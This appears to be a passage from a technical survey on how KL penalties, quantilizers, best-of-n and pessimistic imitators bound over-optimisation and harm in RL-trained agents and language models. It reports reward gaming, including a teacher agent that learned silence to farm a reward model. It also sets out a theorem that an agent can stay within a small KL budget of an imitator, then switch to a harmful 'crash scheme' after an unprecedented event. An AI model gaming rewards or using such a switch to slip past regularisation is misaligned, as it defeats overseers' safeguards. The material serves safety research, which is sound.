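where A is a factor that grows with the range of the rewards. The last two terms are the trade-off between regularisation and estimation again. With the best τ, the whole bound is proportional to √(C(π*)/n). The data therefore need to cover only the policy the designer would like to match. Methods such as DPO have guarantees that generally require the data to cover every policy the method might choose.

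Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only as 1/log n, even at the best temperature τ. DPO over-optimises if τ is below about 1/(2 log n), and the loss from regularisation dominates if τ is higher. With a million comparisons, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/log n is 0.07.

The guarantee makes two demanding assumptions. People's choices must follow the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another grow exponentially with the difference in reward, and the set of policies must contain the optimum for the new penalty. The factor A contains exp(2R_max), where R_max is the highest possible reward, so it exceeds 22,000 when rewards run from 0 to 5. The best τ also depends on C(π*), which the designer doesn't know. Choosing τ without using C(π*) still gives a guarantee,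 but the bound becomes proportional to C(π*)/√n.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on a summarisation task. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| τ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

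With the usual settings for DPO (the first row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates longer training and a much lower temperature. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) reports a failure to reproduce χPO's stability over several passes. The theoretical case for the penalty is therefore stronger than the experimental one.

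Changing the penalty also leaves errors in the reward uncorrected. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" for this reason and favours correcting the reward itself. It also notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models has succeeded without a KL penalty.

### Entropy bonuses in place of a KL penalty

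An entropy bonus keeps the agent close to choosing actions uniformly at random, which is usually very far from the data used to train the reward model. The two-part split therefore gives no reason to expect the bonus to limit estimation error.

Çağatan and Akgün tested this on the same summarisation task, using language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained both with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method, and replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus divided by response length. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

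For the smaller model, training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ led to over-optimisation with every entropy coefficient tested, although KL-regularised training worked well at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, results with the entropy bonus were reasonably good, but a run without it also won about 50% of comparisons, so the lower learning rate probably explains the improvement better than the bonus does. For comparison, well-behaved KL runs won 50–55%, and the model before reinforcement learning won 30–35%.

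With the larger model, no run with an entropy bonus did better than the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. KL-regularised training still did well at 10⁻⁶. Tightening the limit on the size of each update did not fix the entropy runs.

Entropy rose in the over-optimised runs and declined in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the entropy bonus makes reward hacking worse, but the correlation could also arise because a policy becomes more random once it is drifting. When they penalised entropy instead, the penalty prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one.

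In their results, a KL penalty did not always prevent over-optimisation. Of two KL-regularised runs that differed only in the penalty's coefficient, one reached a high win rate and the other over-optimised. With the entropy bonus, the larger and smaller models reached almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, but only the larger one collapsed. A safe KL budget for one model may therefore be too large for another, even on the same data.

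### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward

For best-of-n, the number of samples plays the part of the temperature. At least one of the n draws is truly optimal with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the winner's estimated reward is then at least as high as that draw's. No density ratio exceeds n, so the coverage coefficient is at most n. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same split gives

true gap ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ + s(√n + √(1/p)).

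With p = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this bound is 0.41 for n = 10, 0.11 for n = 50 and 0.35 for n = 1,000. Drawing more samples helps until the agent has probably drawn a good action. After that, it mainly increases the chance of choosing an action whose reward is overestimated. Aminian and colleagues cite a separate 2025 paper by Audrey Huang and others that proves that best-of-n over-optimises at large n and also proposes a chi-squared remedy.

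The bound of Aminian and colleagues also covers soft best-of-n at temperature τ. Let p̂ be the base policy's probability of the actions with the highest estimated reward. With both reward functions scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

true gap ≤ s_τ(√(1/p̂) + √(1/p)) + √(2 log(1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/n)) + τ log(1/p).

The three terms are the losses from estimation, from drawing only n samples and from the softer choice. The quantity s_τ² = τ log E_{π₀}[exp(e²/τ)] is an average of squared errors that gives more weight to large errors as τ falls. For plain best-of-n, the last term disappears but s_τ becomes the largest error on any action. A softer choice can therefore have a smaller bound on the loss when a few errors are much larger than the rest.

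This compares upper bounds, and a method with a lower bound may still have a higher actual loss. The bound is also uninformative for most long texts. If the base policy writes the top-scoring text once in a million attempts, √(1/p̂) is 1,000, and the bound is informative only if s_τ is below 0.001.

In Aminian and colleagues' experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and another language model judged its answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n produced less harmless answers at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. The effect was small, as the normalised scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85.

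The next table gives each method's true gap in the earlier example with one overrated action, first at the method's best setting and then with q or τ divided by ten or n multiplied by ten.

| Method | Best setting | True gap | True gap with the stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | τ = 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Best-of-n | n = 65 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
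| KL penalty | τ = 0.15 | 0.038 | 1.0 |

The example favours methods that respond weakly to the size of a score, because its only error is rare and extreme. Errors spread over many common actions would hurt all four methods. But the example still shows how quickly a fixed KL penalty can fail when the temperature is too low.

### Exploring beyond the data

An agent that can request new rewards during training need not rely on the rewards recorded in data from the base policy. Huang and colleagues note that such feedback reduces over-optimisation but is often too costly. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separate two requirements of this approach: the number of responses for which the learner requests a reward, and the number it has to generate to find responses worth asking about.

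They measure coverage by the largest density ratio between π_τ and the base policy. Poor coverage need not increase the number of rewards. For policies described by d numerical features, an earlier exploration method needs only about d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the optimum, whatever the base policy. But in the worst case, any algorithm that reaches the model by sampling from it must generate at least about

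min{largest density ratio, exp(R/τ)}

responses, where R is the highest possible reward. If a base model finds a certain kind of proof once in a million attempts and π_τ finds it almost always, learning π_τ can take about a million samples, even if the learner needs to check only a few of them. The density ratio that limits hidden harm thus also sets a minimum computing cost.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and runs in time polynomial in this ratio. It uses extra computation to sample from the base model and narrow down which responses to explore. They also prove that changing only the training objective cannot match this efficiency if the learner must always explore with policies of the same simple form as the one it is learning. Their results apply to models in which only the final linear layer changes, so they are at best a rough guide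 to full fine-tuning.

Under further assumptions, exploring token by token replaces the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens. For the lock with a 20-digit code and a uniform base policy, this would reduce the ratio from 10²⁰ to 10 at each digit. But the learner must then be able to predict from known features how promising a partly entered code is, and a lock gives no indication of this.

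### Estimating the dynamics

Over many steps, an agent may know the rewards but not how its actions change the state. Liu determines how much data the agent needs to learn the KL-regularised optimum. The process has m state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, and an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ). A simulator samples a next state for any pair the agent chooses. The agent samples every pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the soft Bellman equation as if the estimates were exact.

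Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum from every starting state after about

mH³/(ε max{ε, τ}) + mH

samples. No algorithm can need substantially fewer in the worst case, as long as ε is below about min{H, H²/τ}. The count is polynomial in the horizon, unlike the exponential one for reweighted trajectories in the jackpot problem.

Here ε measures the shortfall with the penalty included. When ε is above τ, the count is about mH³/ε², the same as without regularisation. When ε is below τ, it falls to about mH³/(ετ). This is because the penalised shortfall is τ times a KL divergence, which grows with the square of the error when errors are small. An error of x in the Q-values therefore adds about x²/τ to the shortfall, instead of about x, when x is small compared with τ.

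The saving mostly disappears if the goal is plain reward. A policy π̂ whose penalised score is within ε of the best satisfies

R* − R(π̂) ≤ τD(π*‖π₀) + ε,

by the same three-line argument as before, with ε added. This is the two-part split for many steps. Take 1,000 states, ten actions, H = 100 and a uniform base policy. Learning π_τ to within 1 takes on the order of 10⁹ samples at τ = 10 and 10¹⁰ at τ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a guarantee that regularisation costs at most 1 in plain reward requires τ ≤ 0.0043, far below ε, so the count remains about 10¹⁰. Regularisation reduces the amount of data substantially only when D(π*‖π₀) is well below one nat for the whole task. At this horizon, even a base policy that takes an optimal action 99% of the time has a divergence of about one nat.

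Liu traces the factor H³ to repeated visits. If a path returns to the same uncertain transition about H times, the same estimation error affects it each time. When no path can visit an uncertain pair twice, this method's error for a given amount of data grows only as H² once the data are plentiful. In simulations at H = 40, the error stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted rate over a wide range of sample sizes.

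The sample count does not depend on the base policy's coverage, because the simulator lets the learner test any action in any state. A learner that has only records of the base policy's behaviour cannot do this, and its estimates are worst for transitions that rarely appear in those records.

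## When the base policy only imitates the trusted one

Designers seldom have exact probabilities for the trusted policy's actions, so they train a model to imitate its recorded behaviour and keep the agent close to that model. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), for example, KL-regularises its planner to a fitted estimate of past behaviour. The harm bounds then limit the agent only relative to the imitation model, which may give some probability to actions that the trusted policy never takes.

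### Close to the model, far from the people

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can have a small divergence from a model that closely imitates the trusted policy and still have a large divergence from the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a certain action, the model takes it with a small probability ε/2, and the agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the model is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes.

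In the trading example, suppose that careful traders never run the crash scheme, and that an otherwise exact model of them runs it 0.01% of the time. The traders' divergence from the model is 0.0001 nats, which looks like a nearly perfect fit. Yet a KL-regularised agent with this model as its base policy runs the scheme 9.3% of the time at τ = 0.5. A quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds, but it is now a multiple of the model's expected harm instead of the traders', which is zero.

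Training an imitator controls the divergence in the less useful order. The data contain only actions that the demonstrators took, so learning to predict them reduces KL(trusted‖model), not KL(model‖trusted). A Bayesian mixture has an especially strong guarantee of this sort. It starts with a countable collection of candidate models ν, gives each a prior weight w(ν), and predicts with the weighted average

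ξ(history) = Σ w(ν) ν(history).

As data arrive, weight shifts to the candidates that predicted them well. If the trusted policy μ is one of the candidates, ξ is never less than w(μ) times μ, an inequality that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, also use. Hence

KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ log(1/w(μ))

over any length of time. With a prior weight of one in a million, the total never exceeds 13.8 nats. But an agent that exploits the model's mistakes can still have an infinite divergence from μ.

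More data makes those mistakes rarer, though slowly. Suppose an imitator starts with a uniform prior over the chance that the trusted policy takes some action. If the policy does not take the action on any of n occasions, the imitator gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2). Making the action certain then takes 9.2 nats if n is 10,000 and 13.8 nats if n is a million. This applies when the same situation recurs many times, but in a new situation more data may not help at all.

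### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian mixture whose candidates are all programs that output probabilities. A program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. An event E is any set of histories, such as those in which a share index has just closed above 10,000. E is unprecedented if it has not happened before. The agent's utility function U scores histories up to a final time m from 0 to 1.

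Suppose E happens for the first time after history h, and let V* be the highest utility that any policy can then expect. For every v below V*, there is a policy π with expected utility above v and

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d.

The constant d is the length of the code for a search and some routine steps, and is the same for every event, utility function and time. Cohen and colleagues give Δ/log 2, which is looser but also valid. The divergence covers all the agent's actions from then until m, for the observations that make it largest. So a policy that is nearly optimal for a flawed utility function can be within a fixed divergence of the imitator, however safe the trusted policy is.

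The proof pairs each candidate ν with a second program ν′, which behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then switches to π. The switch takes at most Δ extra bits, so ν′ has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of ν. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so data cannot change the ratio of their weights. Summing over all candidates shows that, when E happens, programs that switch to π hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging under π gives the bound.

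In the trading example, one hypothesis is that the traders will always behave as they have so far. Another is that they will do so until the index first closes above 10,000, and then run the crash scheme at every opportunity. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first, whether the record contains a thousand trades or a billion. The agent can copy the imitator until the index closes above 10,000, which uses none of its budget, and then switch to the scheme, which uses 13.9 nats.

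A quantilizer over whole plans has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the imitator makes the switch with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes it with probability at most one in 10,000, whereas an agent with the corresponding KL budget of 4.6 nats could make it 38% of the time.

More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching time step T is an event about as complex as the number T, and there are always large but simple numbers ahead, such as powers of ten. The result doesn't limit how long an agent must wait for a simple event. After a million steps, the next power of ten is nine million steps away, and an agent whose task ends sooner cannot use it.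 Other kinds of novelty matter more in practice. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### What the theorem idealises

The theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy exists near the imitator. But an agent that exactly maximises expected utility under a KL budget of Δ log 2 must do at least as well as that policy. The danger therefore also depends on whether near-maximal utility is harmful and whether the agent is capable enough to find a near-optimal policy.

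Solomonoff induction is also not computable, and no real imitator considers every program. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so imitators may fail in the same way as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the same preference for short programs. That argument is a conjecture, so it does not by itself show that the theorem applies to neural networks. An imitator that considers a narrower set of programs could avoid the problem by excluding those that suddenly switch behaviour, but it might then fail to imitate people who change their behaviour in new circumstances.

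Budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to a Δ of only 14 and 29 bits. A program that searches for good policies would be far longer than 29 bits in any ordinary programming language, so the theorem does not show that a total budget of 20 nats is unsafe.

The bound also depends slightly on the length of the history. The term K(vξ(h)) measures the complexity of a target that determines when the search stops. The designer can round v to a few digits, but ξ(h) becomes extremely small as observations accumulate, and describing how small takes some bits. If the observations contain a trillion bits of information, this can take about 40 bits, or 28 nats. The bound can therefore grow with the length of the history, but only roughly logarithmically.

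The theorem is a more serious problem for methods whose allowance grows with time. At 0.08 nats per token, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has a total allowance of 800 nats, enough for a switch that takes 1,150 bits to describe. With a fixed penalty instead of a budget, the agent incurs the penalty of τΔ log 2 once and then collects the extra reward for the rest of the task.

### The silent teacher

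In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model. Their base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model they described as nearly state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token episode. The agent's network mixed its own token probabilities with Mixtral's, in proportions chosen to keep the whole episode within a KL budget. This budget rose gradually from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

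The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and shorter turns left room for more replies in the episode. They also switched from double to single spacing, which saved more tokens. The agents with 10 nats also shifted towards saying nothing, but could not do so reliably. Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used little of the remaining budget.

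GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the less optimised teacher. The 95% margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
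| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and they discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable for studying well-optimised agents, but the results then don't show how often training leads to this behaviour. The results also rely on an automated judge. Human judges would probably also prefer a teacher who speaks, but their percentages could be quite different.

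Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents moved further from human behaviour than from the base policy. An agent within 10 nats of the base policy can always be silent only if the base policy is silent at least once in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that real teachers ignore their students that often, so they estimate that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data. Nobody measured how often real teachers are silent, and the argument is weaker for an agent that is only sometimes silent. If the agent was silent in half its conversations, it was more than 10 nats from that process only if real teachers are silent in fewer than about one in two billion.

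Mixtral may instead have predicted its training data accurately. A general language model learns from many kinds of text besides records of teachers, possibly including blank worksheets or templates with alternating "Teacher" and "Student" labels. In that case, the mistake would be to treat the training data as a record of trusted behaviour. The designer would have the same problem under either explanation, but a better imitator would solve it only if Mixtral had imitated its data inaccurately.

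The experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple, and probably close to optimal for this reward, but it would be just as simple if the reward were different. The agent also began its switch at the start of the conversation, without waiting for an unprecedented event. The experiment does support the broader claim that an agent can diverge only slightly from an imitator and still move towards simple behaviour that the demonstrators would rarely show.

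### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents still left about the same share of their replies empty, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, although the lower divergence per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally.

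The per-token average is misleading because most of the divergence comes from the agent's switch to a new pattern of behaviour. After the switch, the agent mostly follows the imitator's own predictions, and a longer episode gives it more time in the new pattern. An average of 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens, or about 10 nats in total, could come from slight changes of wording throughout or entirely from a single switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence.

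A total budget has its own drawback in long tasks. An agent with 20 nats for a month's work cannot make many independent improvements on the base policy, even if each is harmless.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different imitator as the base policy so that the guarantee applies to the trusted policy itself. They take this "pessimistic" imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who adapted it from a cautious reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It ranks its candidate models from highest to lowest current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. If the kept models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining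 probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models of the traders remain plausible and have equal weight.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Bayesian mixture | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the index fund | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Trade on news | 30% | 39.9% | 34.95% | 30% |
| Run the crash scheme | 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Ask a trader | – | – | – | 10% |

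If the trusted policy μ is among the kept models, the pessimistic imitator ν_α never gives an action more probability than μ does. It follows that log(π/ν_α) is at least log(π/μ) for every action, and therefore

KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π‖ν_α).

Limiting an agent's KL divergence from the imitator then also limits its KL divergence from the trusted policy. If the trusted policy never takes an action, an agent with finite divergence from the imitator never takes it either. By the same inequality, a quantilizer's cap also holds relative to the trusted policy, because a policy that never exceeds ν_α/q never exceeds μ/q.

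The guarantee requires μ to stay among the kept models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that μ is never dropped with probability at least 1 − α/w(μ), because data generated by μ are unlikely ever to reduce its weight far below its initial value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar argument to bound the probability of harm across all theories that remain plausible.

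### What the guarantee costs

An agent regularised to this imitator must sometimes ask for help. If the minimum probabilities at a step add up to s, an agent that always acts without asking has a divergence of at least log(1/s) at that step. In the table, s is 0.9, so each decision adds at least 0.105 nats, and a budget of 10 nats lasts for at most about 95 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally with a person available to choose instead.

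Requests for help become rarer with time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| α^−3 (24/w(μ) + 12).

The total number of requests may still be infinite, but their frequency must decline towards zero. In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate models and α = 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left the agency. With equal prior weights, the bound for this problem is about 2 × 10^50, so it gives no useful estimate of how much help a system would need.

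The designer must also choose α without knowing w(μ). If w(μ) is one in a billion and the designer accepts a 1% chance of losing the guarantee, α must be at most 10^−11. A larger α may exclude the trusted policy, and a smaller one keeps more models and leads to more requests for help. The guarantee also assumes that one candidate matches the trusted policy exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is infeasible in many settings. They think a close approximation might be enough if it gives bad events low probability, but they have not proved this.

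Even when all these assumptions hold, the only safeguard is the KL budget relative to the trusted policy, which gives weak protection against rare events. The budget may also keep the agent from using the best strategies that people would never try. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe, but they could not test this because nobody knew how to compute the imitator at a practical scale.

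### Practical approximations

An ensemble of neural networks is an obvious substitute for the kept models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Ordinary imitators may also share a mistake. If every network in the ensemble assigns repeated silence a probability of one in 10,000, the minimum is also one in 10,000. The pessimistic imitator avoids this only because one of its candidates is the trusted policy.

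Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an efficient method for sampling outputs on which k models agree. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. With R = 1 and s = 1, this is the minimum rule applied to k models.

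The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. An agent within b nats of the resulting distribution is also within b + log R nats of the average of those models. For R = 4, log R is about 1.4 nats.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a card number in its images. Choosing a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The sample is small, and the unsafe source was easy to detect from its probabilities because it always produced the same image for a given prompt, sample number and key. Long texts are harder because even safe language models may assign very little probability to the same outputs, in which case the method nearly always abstains. Kalai and colleagues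 did not test it as a base policy for reinforcement learning.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble of learned rewards can guard against errors in the reward, but not against errors in how the reference policy imitates the trusted one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this minimum but still measures KL divergence from a single fixed reference policy, so any errors in that policy remain.

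Other work develops the option of asking for help or stopping. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. They prove that its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions can both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

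*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator that moves to an environment with different dynamics. The imitator follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of others that also fit them. For deterministic policies, it stops the first time one of the others would act differently. With n demonstrations and about as many recordings from the new environment, both its stopping rate in the old environment and its excess cost before stopping in the new one shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of possible policies. This holds when the total cost of a run has a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the run's length.

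Unlike the pessimistic imitator's guarantee, this result has an extension that covers demonstrators who match none of the candidate policies exactly. But the method needs recordings of the states the demonstrator visits in the new environment, though not of the actions taken there, and no such recordings exist for an event that has never happened.
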